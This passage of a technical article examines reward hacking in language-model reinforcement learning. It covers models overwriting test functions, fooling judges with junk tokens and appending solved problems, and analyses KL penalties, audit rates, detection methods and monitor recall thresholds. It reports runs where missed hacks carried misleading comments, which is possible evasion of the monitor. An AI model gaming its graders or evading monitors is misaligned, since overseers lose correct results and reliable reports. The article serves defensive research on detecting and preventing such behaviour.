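At β = 0.4 the exploit stays near 1%, but the model also never learns to solve the hard problem reliably. No β holds back the exploit while letting through an honest solution that starts out equally rare. The penalty does less damage on problems the model can already solve fairly often, so it is easiest to defend there. A fixed reference also helps on those problems, because an exploit and an honest solution with the same reward keep their starting ratio. If the exploit starts at 0.09% and the honest solution at 20%, the exploit never exceeds 0.45% of answers at any β, provided it doesn't spread from other prompts.

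*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* compared training on coding tasks with and without a KL penalty, using three models of seven or eight billion parameters. The rate of gaming the tests rose from about 4% to between 55% and 61% without the penalty, and to between 42% and 48% with it. This was a poor trade, because the penalty undid about a quarter of the extra gaming but gave up about two-fifths of the improvement in correct solutions. The trade was better for sycophancy, where the penalty on Llama-3.1-8B undid about 41% of the increase and gave up about 26% of the gain in helpfulness.

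Ackermann and colleagues found that the value of the penalty depends on the grader. They trained Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics, once with a rule-based checker and once with a small language model as judge. They also tried a penalty on the size of the gradient, discussed below. These are the accuracies on test problems:

| Model size and grader | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
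|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, rule-based | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 1.5 billion, rule-based | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 0.5 billion, judge | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5 billion, judge | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the models learned to fool the judge with piles of brackets and invented HTML tags. The KL penalty prevented most of the damage in the larger model, though the 1.9% figure for that model comes from a single run. So the penalty can help a lot when an exploit looks very unlike ordinary text. But the overwritten `run_tests()` is a few lines of ordinary Python, so the policy is penalized only for how rare it is.

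A second objection is that the penalty covers the whole distribution of answers, and the exploit is a small part of it. Full takeover by the overwrite adds 7 nats of KL per answer, while honest training that shifts a 500-token answer by just 0.05 nats per token adds 25. A penalty strong enough to outweigh the exploit's extra reward would mostly suppress unrelated changes in style, length and reasoning.

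### What the penalty can't guarantee

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely when the grader's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Some policies can then earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence from the reference policy, yet may be no more useful than the reference.

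A policy can raise its average reward with little KL divergence from the reference model by exploiting very rarely for very large rewards. Suppose that the chance of a reward above t under the reference model is 1/t³. A policy that puts 1% of its answers above t = 100 gains at least one point of average reward, with a divergence of only about 0.08 nats. Putting 0.01% of its answers above t = 10,000 gains at least as much, with a divergence of about 0.002 nats. The divergence needed for the same gain approaches zero as the exploits become rarer and their rewards larger.

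A pass-or-fail grader can't give extremely large rewards, and Kwa and colleagues say that a bounded reward rules out this failure. They also tested two open reward models and found their scores consistent with light tails. The failure is therefore mainly a concern for unbounded rewards such as profit or speed, where clipping the reward helps partly but introduces its own distortions. But their reassuring result for light tails assumes that the grader's errors are independent of the answer's real quality. An exploit violates that assumption, because the grader's error occurs exactly on answers that don't do the task.

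Moya and colleagues give a more general bound that also covers pass-or-fail graders. They show that under exact gradient ascent on the stated objective, starting at the reference, the divergence never exceeds (1 − p)/β, where p is the share of answers the grader accepts at the start. The penalty restricts how far the policy moves but not in which direction, and the exploit's share of answers can change by at most the square root of half the divergence. With p near zero, this bound rules nothing out unless β is above 0.5, and limiting the exploit's rise to ten percentage points would require a β of about 50.

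They also prove that no penalty computed only from the policy, the reference and the grader can guarantee fewer exploits without losing correct answers. Two worlds could have the same prompts, grader and reference model, but in the first, answers of type A are correct and answers of type B are exploits, while in the second it's the other way round. The grader accepts both types in both worlds, so every training step is identical. An update that makes exploits rarer in the first world therefore makes correct answers rarer in the second.

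The theorem is about guarantees, and as Moya and colleagues say, a penalty may still work on a particular task. A team usually knows something the theorem leaves out, for example that the reference model solves the task's prompts honestly far more often than it cheats. Staying near the reference is useful on such prompts, but on prompts the reference can't solve, the penalty doesn't favor a correct answer over an exploit.

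### Early stopping and other penalties

An older experiment also raised doubts about the penalty. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained policies against imperfect reward models and used a larger model's score in place of human judgment as the true score. This score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the true score at a given distance. It only made the policy stop moving sooner, much as ending the run early would have, although they cautioned that this might depend on the training settings.

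In the one-logit model the equivalence is exact. The penalty slows the logit and stops it 1/β above its starting point, but can't change its path. A real network has many parameters, so a penalty could in principle steer it along a better path.

Ackermann and colleagues tested this more recently on summarization, again with a stronger model as the true judge. No fixed β matched the scores they got by periodically resetting the reference policy. Summaries from a one-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the human-written ones 62.2% of the time with a fixed reference policy and 78.1% with resets. This seems to conflict with the arithmetic above, in which resets only let the policy drift further. They attribute the gain to the long rounds between resets, which they say move the policy into regions where small parameter changes hardly change the reward and where reward models are more accurate.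 They did not test resets on an exploit like the overwrite.

Ackermann and colleagues' gradient penalty applies the same idea directly by subtracting a multiple of the squared size of the reward gradient from the objective. It did best in all four rows of the table above. Each update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, which is small compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating answers. The method relies on exploits being sharp peaks in reward, so that small changes to the policy lose them. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that it could favour an exploit that is flat but wrong. Overwriting `run_tests()` may be such an exploit, since many different versions of the function earn full reward. Moya and colleagues' theorem also applies to this penalty.

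*Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares the states that the two policies visit, whereas most penalties compare their choices of action. It also replaces KL with the *chi-squared divergence*, which averages the squared ratio π/π_ref over the reference and subtracts one. Comparing states matters most in environments where a small change in action leads to a very different state. When a model writes a single answer, the state is just the text so far, so the choice of divergence probably matters more than comparing states.

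The chi-squared divergence penalizes making rare answers common much more heavily than KL does. Raising the overwrite from 0.09% to half of answers gives a KL divergence of 2.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 277. With a penalty of 0.01 times the chi-squared divergence, the overwrite would settle at about 4.6% on a prompt where honest attempts fail. Under the same penalty, an honest solution would reach about 50% if it started at 1%, and 100% if it started at 20%. A KL penalty that held the overwrite to 4.6% would hold those honest solutions to about 35% and 93%. The chi-squared penalty therefore separates the exploit from honest solutions better, but only because the exploit is rarer, and it would also suppress an equally rare honest solution. *Correlated Proxies* tested each combination of divergence and target at several strengths, with five seeds each, in environments where unpenalized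 training always led to reward hacking, and found that chi-squared penalties on visited states can prevent it. The researchers warn that penalties on states are harder to implement than penalties on actions.

### Choosing a value

A team can calculate the threshold for its own run by dividing the reward gap by ln((1 − p0)/p0), where p0 is the highest starting rate consistent with its samples. It can then check which version of the penalty its trainer implements. For an undivided gap of three points and a p0 of 0.09%, holding the exploit to 1% requires a β of about 1.2 under the stated objective. At that β, an honest solution that starts at 1% would end at only about 10%. If the team can't accept that limit on honest solutions, it shouldn't rely on the penalty to prevent this exploit.

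A small KL penalty can still be worth keeping. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, runs that trained on somewhat outdated rollouts were unstable without a penalty and stable at β = 0.005. A team that keeps the penalty should use the original model as the fixed reference. If it monitors the model's reasoning, it should also leave the reasoning tokens out of the penalty.

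## Deciding when to stop and what to correct

A KL penalty strong enough to suppress an exploit also limits how well the policy learns the intended task, so most teams will train with a penalty that an exploit can overcome. They therefore need a way to detect the exploit while it is still rare and a plan for responding to it.

Stopping the run limits the time the exploit has to grow, much as a KL penalty does. But the grader is still flawed, and the model uses the exploit more often than it did at the start, so stopping helps only if the team corrects something before restarting. Suppose a team stops when the overwrite has grown from 0.09% to 5% of answers, then resumes from that checkpoint with the same grader. The wait until takeover is then 42% of what it was at the start under the replicator law, and 2% under the plain gradient.

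### How many answers to audit, and how often

*Auditing* a rollout means checking its correctness with something other than the training grader, such as stricter tests or a human reader. If 1% of rollouts are exploits, a random sample needs about 300 rollouts to have a 95% chance of containing at least one exploit.

How often the team needs such a sample depends on how fast the exploit grows. Prime Intellect's planted word "silver" rose from near zero to half of answers in about 20 steps. At that rate, a team that audits 300 rollouts every 20 steps could find nothing just before the exploit reaches 1%, and the exploit would be at about 45% by the next audit. It would be at about 8% with audits every ten steps, and about 3% with audits every five.

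Spreading the audits evenly over the steps works better. If the exploit's log-odds rise by r per step, its shares at all the steps until it reaches a share s add up to about −ln(1 − s)/r. Auditing m random rollouts per step therefore finds m times that many exploits on average. A 95% chance of finding at least one requires an average of 3, so

m = 3r / (−ln(1 − s))

The forest words grew at about 0.22 per step and the overwrite at about 0.07, which gives these figures:

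| Exploit's share by the time an audit finds it | Audits per step at 0.22 | Steps left before takeover | Audits per step at 0.07 | Steps left before takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66 | 21 | 21 | 66 |
| 5% | 13 | 13 | 4 | 42 |
| 10% | 6 | 10 | 2 | 31 |

Thirteen audits per step is about 5% of a batch of 256. If the exploit grows faster as it becomes more common, as it does under the plain gradient, it stays rare for longer, so the same audits find more examples early on.

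Auditing only accepted answers reduces the number that need checking, because an exploit is by definition an accepted answer. If the model solves 20% of problems and exploits the grader in 1% of answers, about one accepted answer in 21 is an exploit. A sample of 62 accepted answers is then about as likely to include an exploit as a random sample of 300 from all answers.

Finding one exploit is not enough reason to stop training. If the exploit rate stayed constant at 0.09%, 13 audits per step would find two or three exploits over 200 steps. Two would turn up within the same ten steps by chance in roughly one such run in eight, and three in roughly one in 200. Waiting for three reduces false alarms, but finding three by the time exploits reach a given share of rollouts takes about twice as many audits as finding one.

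A team can estimate beforehand how fast a known exploit is likely to grow by asking the untrained model to produce it. Wang and colleagues found that in five of their six CHERRL runs with hacking, the rewarded feature became at least 40% more common within 100 steps of onset. The exception was the layout feature on VerInstruct, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers. When asked to produce each feature, the untrained model succeeded in 95% to 100% of attempts for the favoured words, the blessings and the self-praise, but in only 66% for the layout. The size of the reward bonus made almost no difference to the speed after onset. If the untrained model can easily carry out an exploit when told to, the team should plan for the fast column of the table.

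### Why the training log is not enough

The trainer already records the average reward, but a rise in it is not enough to signal an exploit because it rises in healthy runs too. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) trained language models with 14 billion parameters to grade mathematics solutions and used them as the reward for a seven-billion-parameter model. One grader judged only the final answer, one judged each step, and one also explained its judgments.

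All three graders failed in the same way when the researchers left out their checks on answer format. The policy learned to attempt the problem and then append an unrelated one that it could already solve, and the grader gave full marks for the appended problem. With the two graders that judged steps, the reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps. With the answer-only grader, training progressed smoothly until about step 400 and then collapsed. Accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero.

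A 200-step pilot with the answer-only grader would have looked fine, and so would the first 399 steps of the full run. The maximum reward was suspicious because the same model trained on true answers solved only about 38% of the test problems, but that comparison uses information from outside the log. In another run, Rahman and colleagues rewarded the model for agreeing with the most common of 16 answers. Accuracy kept pace with the run trained on true answers for about 150 steps, then collapsed when the model began giving identical wrong answers.

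Variance in reward within a group is no better as an early alarm, because it peaks at about the time of takeover.

The argument Moya and colleagues use against penalties also shows that no statistic computed from the log alone can detect exploits in general, even if the log holds every prompt, answer, reward, gradient and set of model weights. Training never uses the correctness labels, so a run in which every accepted answer is correct can produce exactly the same log as one in which some are wrong. For two such runs, any alarm computed from the log has the same chance of detecting exploits as of raising a false alarm.

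Knowing that exploits exist doesn't help to find them. Whatever rule we use to label accepted answers from the log, for each accepted answer there is a possible world, consistent with the log, in which the rule mislabels that answer at least half the time.

They illustrated this with a small simulated run that they scored under three different sets of correctness labels. Acceptance rose along the same curve each time, but correctness rose under two sets of labels and eventually fell under the third.

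The proof covers alarms that use only the log, so an alarm that also uses knowledge of the task can work. An audit supplies this knowledge as correctness labels. Other alarms depend on an assumption about what honest work looks like, and they are only as reliable as that assumption.

### Alarms that add an assumption

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* assumes that exploiting a flaw takes less reasoning than solving the problem. Its method, TRACE, cuts off a model's written reasoning at several points, forces an answer at each, and records the reward. A model that uses a loophole can earn the reward almost at once, while one that solves the problem honestly usually needs most of its reasoning first. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the fraction of reasoning kept, and TRACE counts any score above the untrained model's average as hacking.

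In the main mathematics test, each problem included its correct answer disguised as a problem number. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to copy the number while writing plausible reasoning. TRACE detected this hacking with an F1 score of nearly 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of hacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. On coding problems, where the prompt contained a solution, TRACE scored about 0.6, while a 32-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning scored less than 0.1. Neither reasoning length nor KL divergence separated models that hacked from those that did not.

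TRACE could be especially useful where a KL penalty has removed the exploit from the written reasoning. It also helped to find an unknown flaw. The researchers sorted answers into two clusters by score and asked a language model how the clusters differed, and its answer identified the problem number as the leak.

The method has several weaknesses as an early alarm. In the mathematics test, the researchers began measuring only after the hacking model's reward had overtaken an honest model's, so the result is weak evidence about exploits at 1%. The threshold is too high if the untrained model already exploits the grader. The method fails if the model stops writing reasoning, as a 1.5-billion-parameter model did in one setting. If training makes the model pad its reasoning on easy problems, the score rises without any hacking.

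Wang and colleagues instead gave the log to a language model agent. For each rollout, the agent sees the training step, prompt, answer, total score and grading criteria, but not the clean score or the bonus for the planted feature. It can read the data, check for suspicious features, run its own calculations and track its hypotheses. It first compares early answers with late ones and proposes a shortcut that the policy may have learned. It then measures how common the shortcut is, narrows down the step at which it began to spread, and checks high-scoring answers around that step. If it rejects all its hypotheses, it raises no alarm.

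The best version found the hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of when the hacking began was off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the slow layout run, where its estimate was 82 steps late. In the other five runs it was off by 4 to 16 steps. General coding agents given the same logs also found hacking in every run, but their average errors were 33 to 70 steps. Two simpler monitors that judged the reasoning at each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

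This agent would be useful for choosing a checkpoint to return to. The evidence that it could stop a run in time is weaker, because it compares early answers with late ones, and the late answers in these logs came from well after onset. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure false alarms.

Another approach is to look for a warning in the exploit rate. Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach an abrupt change, so successive fluctuations become more alike. In *Reward Hacking Is a Phase Transition and We Can See It Coming*, Chauhan (2025) applies a technique from ecology and climate science that detects this pattern. Chauhan tracks the hacking rate at each difficulty level, removes the trend, and raises an alarm when the correlation between successive values exceeds 0.7.

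None of the reported alarms were false, and they came 700 to 2,800 steps ahead. But when only the final answer was rewarded, which is the usual setting, the method raised an alarm at one of the three difficulty levels where hacking emerged, a recall of 0.33. Chauhan doesn't state whether these figures come from real training or from simulation. The method also needs a reliable count of exploits at every step, and a team that has one can monitor it directly.

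EleutherAI's importance-sampling trends distinguished the exploits that would spread from those that wouldn't, but they too work only for exploits that somebody has already described. Of these alarms, only audits can catch a rare, unknown exploit without assuming how the model carries it out.

### When honest skill rises and then falls

A run with a flawed grader often teaches the model something useful before the exploit takes over. If p is the share of answers the grader accepts and q is the share of those that are exploits, the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). It falls whenever

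p × (rise in q) > (1 − q) × (rise in p)

Suppose the grader accepts 60% of answers and a fifth of those are exploits (the hacked share), so that 48% of answers are correct. If acceptance rises by 0.5 points per step, that alone raises correctness by 0.4 points per step. Each point the hacked share rises lowers correctness by 0.6 points, so correctness keeps improving as long as the hacked share rises by less than about 0.67 points per step. Exploits can therefore already be common and growing when correctness peaks.

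The right time to stop therefore depends on whether the team can repair the grader. If it can, it should stop at the first reliable sign of the exploit, because the repaired run can recover the legitimate learning lost by stopping early. If it can't repair the grader and wants the most accurate model possible, it should look for the point where accuracy peaks, and accept that the model will exploit the grader in a noticeable share of its answers.

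The peak in accuracy is hard to detect during training. With 300 audited answers per checkpoint and an accuracy near 50%, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 4 points. With 2,500 answers it is still 1.4 points. By the time a fall is clear, training is well past the best checkpoint. It is easier to save checkpoints often and choose among them afterwards on a fresh set of problems.

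*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2024) derives a stopping rule for small environments that can be described completely. The rule treats the grader's reward and the true reward as directions in space. If the team knows the largest possible angle between them, it can stop at the point beyond which progress on the grader's reward might reduce the true reward. Because the rule is cautious, it can miss some real improvement. For a language model with a flawed test suite, nobody knows that angle, and estimating it would require correctness labels from outside the grader.

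A fixed number of steps is not a reliable stopping rule. In *ScalePRM*, the same seven-billion-parameter policy collapsed anywhere from step 50 to step 400, depending on the grader. Chauhan reports that accuracy began to fall much later, after about 1,500 to 1,667 steps, with all eight types of reward in a set of 24 runs, and calls this tipping point universal.

### Rolling back and repairing the grader

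Once the alarm has gone off, repairing the grader and continuing from the same checkpoint may not be enough. If every rollout in a group overwrites the tests and the repaired grader rejects them all, the rewards are equal and the group provides no gradient away from the exploit. Only groups with an honest success can provide one. In Wu and Tang's experiments, Phi-4-mini solved 1.2% of problems honestly after training with the loophole and 15.2% after training without it. At those rates, about 18% and 93% of groups of 16, respectively, would contain a correct answer.

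Rolling back avoids this. If the exploit is at 5% and its log-odds are rising by 0.22 per step, it was at about 0.6% ten steps earlier and near the overwrite's starting rate of 0.09% twenty steps earlier. If the log-odds are rising at the overwrite's speed of 0.07 per step, the team would have to go back about 58 steps to reach that starting rate. Saving a checkpoint every ten steps is enough in both cases. The team should then measure the exploit rate at the chosen checkpoint by direct sampling. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, models whose hacking rate looked close to zero still quickly learned to hack because of what they had seen in fine-tuning.

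A fix can also introduce a new flaw. Rahman and colleagues stopped the appended problems by requiring exactly one final answer with nothing after it. With that check, training with the grader that explained its judgments produced a better model than training on true answers, averaging 47.4% against 43.9% across six mathematics benchmarks.

Then they tried to make the reward more informative by basing 40% of it on the share of steps judged correct. The policy began to split simple arithmetic into many trivial steps. Its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps at training step 80 to 39 steps at training step 270. Another version of the reward divided each step's credit by the number of steps, and the policy began writing whole solutions as a single step.

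A team can test a repaired grader on saved rollouts with little compute. The new grader should reject the known exploits and still accept the answers that an audit found correct. Passing this test doesn't rule out new exploits, so the team has to measure the starting rate again with the new grader.

### How many exploits a monitor must catch

If a flaw would take too much work to repair, or nobody knows how to repair it, the team can add a monitor that flags suspected exploits and lower the reward for those it flags.

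Suppose that an exploit earns 1 and that all the other rollouts earn 0.2 on average. If the monitor catches a share c of the exploits and gives them 0, exploits earn 1 − c on average. This is below 0.2 only if the monitor catches more than 80% of them. If a caught exploit earns −1, the average is 1 − 2c, and catching more than 40% is enough. In general, if honest rollouts earn m on average and a caught exploit earns −P, the monitor needs

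c > (1 − m)/(1 + P)

| Average honest reward on the prompt | Caught exploits earn 0 | Caught exploits earn −1 | Caught exploits earn −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never enough | 50% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 40% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 10% |

The first row matters most because exploits do best on those prompts. If honest attempts always fail and a caught exploit earns 0, the same as an honest failure, a single undetected exploit is enough to make exploiting worthwhile. A caught exploit therefore has to earn less than an honest failure.

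Larger penalties lower the required recall, but two things limit this effect. The first is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which caps penalties as well as rewards. A lone exploit among 15 failures gets +3.87 if the monitor misses it and −3.87 if the monitor catches it, so even with a penalty of −4 the required recall is 50%, compared with 20% without the division. If three of the other 15 answers are correct, the division raises the required recall at −4 from 16% to about 32%.

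False alarms are the second limit. If the monitor also flags 10% of honest rollouts, and each flagged rollout earns −1, the average honest reward falls from 0.2 to 0.08 and the required recall rises from 40% to 46%. Penalizing correct solutions also slows honest learning.

The alternative is to drop flagged rollouts from the update. Dropped exploits don't push the model in either direction, but missed ones still have a positive advantage, so the average push is toward the exploit unless the monitor catches every case. A monitor that catches 90% of exploits cuts this push tenfold, which may be enough for a short run.

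Both methods work much better early. If every rollout in a group is an exploit, the advantages of the ones the monitor catches and the ones it misses add up to zero, so the update has no net push away from exploiting. It only makes missed exploits more common relative to caught ones, which trains the model to evade the monitor.

### What happened when researchers penalized or dropped exploits

The researchers who built the overwrite environment compared the two methods in late 2025, using three training seeds for each setting. A perfect monitor, which had access to the real tests, showed what was possible. They also tried a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and a judge based on Claude Haiku 4.5:

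| Monitor | Penalizing flagged rollouts | Dropping flagged rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | about 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking, slowly rising |
| Probe, about 80% accurate during training | 0% hacking | one run learned to hack |
| Judge, about 50% accurate during training | protected against hacking | two of three runs learned to hack |

The perfect monitor did not quite stop hacking when it only dropped rollouts from the update. A correct solution that also overwrote the test function did not count as a hack, so it stayed in the update and earned full reward. Attempts to overwrite the tests kept spreading through these solutions.

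Most runs either had almost no hacking or reached 40% to 60%. Across all monitors, hacking exceeded 20% in four runs that dropped rollouts and in one that penalized them. With so few runs, the difference could partly be luck, but it agrees with the arithmetic above.

Recall seems to have mattered more than accuracy. The judge was wrong about half the time, but it caught 85% to 95% of the hacks, and penalizing the rollouts it flagged still worked. An artificially degraded monitor with 90% accuracy did worse. One of its three penalized runs broke out, for an average hack rate of 15%. In that run, a caught exploit earned 0.5, the same as an honest failure, but the 10% of exploits that went undetected earned 3.5. Exploits therefore earned 0.8 on average, more than an honest failure. The researchers calculated that raising the penalty from 3 to 4 points would have cut this average to −0.1.

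A monitor with high recall but low accuracy makes the model learn the real task less well, because it flags legitimate answers as exploits. More accurate monitors gave better coding results whether flagged answers were dropped or penalized. At equal accuracy, dropping them reduced coding performance by about 2.3% less than penalizing them did.

Monitor accuracy also fell by about 16 points during the runs that ended in hacking, but changed little in the others. In one run, answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, a length at which the judge was unreliable. Once the judge was dropping most of each batch, the few hacks it missed made up a large part of the update. In a run with the probe, the missed hacks contained more code comments, some of them misleading. These are single runs, and the researchers regard them only as possible evasion. Even so, a team that uses a monitor in training should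 audit some of the answers it passes, and keep a second monitor out of the reward so that training can't make it less accurate.

### Corrections inside the update

Wu and Tang built the monitor into the advantage calculation. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences on subjects other than coding, with one sentence in each pair describing a shortcut and the other describing the task done properly. They averaged the difference between the model's activations on the two kinds of sentence over 60 of the pairs to get a "shortcut" direction. During training, the method scores each rollout by how far its activations point in that direction and reduces the reward of rollouts that score above their group's average. It does this before GRPO normalizes the rewards, so the normalization can't cancel the reduction.

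In the best version, the method multiplies the reward by 1 − α × S, where S is between 0.5 and 1 and rises with the shortcut score:

| Model | Version | Hacking rate | Problems solved honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | no correction | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | corrected | 24.9% | 12.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | trained without the loophole | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | no correction | 78.9% | 1.9% |
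| Llama-3.2-3B | corrected | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | trained without the loophole | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The correction recovered most of the lost coding skill in Phi-4-mini and about two-thirds of it in Llama. Removing the shortcut direction from the activations while the model wrote its answers, without changing the reward, was much less effective, and hacking stayed at 72.3% and 53.4%.

On Phi-4-mini, raising the strength α from 1 to 2 cut the hacking rate from 84.0% to 24.9%. This is probably because, at α = 1, the multiplier is always positive, so a hack worth 3.5 still earns something, often more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. At α = 2 the multiplier is zero or negative, so a flagged hack earns less than an honest failure. This is the same threshold as in the recall table. It also means that the method penalizes correct answers that happen to score above their group's average.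 In the runs without a loophole, coding results were almost unchanged despite this penalty.

Hacking rates of 15% and 25% are far too high for a finished model. Wu and Tang also tested only the overwrite loophole. Their direction worked because overwriting the tests resembled the shortcuts described in the sentences. An exploit that arises by accident, like most of the early ones EleutherAI found, may not resemble them.

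Moya and colleagues use audits to correct the update. They audit each accepted answer with a fixed probability, say one in four, and count each exploit they find four times to make up for the answers they didn't check. From these counts they estimate the direction in parameter space that would make exploits more common. They remove the part of that direction that would change the overall acceptance rate, then move the model the opposite way. Removing that part keeps the step from making correct answers rarer, because if acceptance stays the same and exploits become rarer, correct answers must become more common.

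They tested the correction on their digit-replacement task, starting from a model that exploited the grader in 39% of answers:

| Training | Correct | Exploits | Audits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 2.2% | 97.2% | 0 |
| Correction, every accepted answer audited | 97.2% | 1.7% | 293 |
| Correction, a quarter of accepted answers audited | 95.2% | 4.4% | 72 |

Removing the part that affects acceptance improved only speed. With every accepted answer audited, the full correction reached 85.0% correct after five rounds, compared with 65.6% for a simpler version that skipped this removal. The simpler version finished slightly higher than the full correction, at 98.4%.

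This is the strongest recovery of any method here, but the conditions were favourable. The audits were always right, the model was tiny, and exploits were so common that almost every batch contained several. If an exploit occurs in 0.09% of rollouts, a batch of 256 contains about 0.23 exploits on average. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers would then find one roughly every 17 steps, so the correction would do nothing on most steps and make a noisy jump on the others. It seems better suited to a run where audits have already found an exploit at a few percent than to preventing one from the start.

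### When a run loses the exploit by itself

Hacking sometimes fades without any correction. The Olmo-32B run lost its exploits, and Golechha and colleagues report that some models forgot how to hack and then learned it again. The grader stayed vulnerable, so any new successful hack could restart the growth. Hacking rebounded similarly in Wu and Tang's runs.

A falling exploit rate is therefore no reason to reduce the audits while the grader is still flawed. It is also a poor reason to keep the current checkpoint, since a model that has forgotten an exploit may relearn it faster than a model that never had it. A team can check this by doing two short training runs with the flawed grader, one from the current checkpoint and one from a checkpoint saved before the exploit first appeared, and comparing how soon the exploit appears in each.
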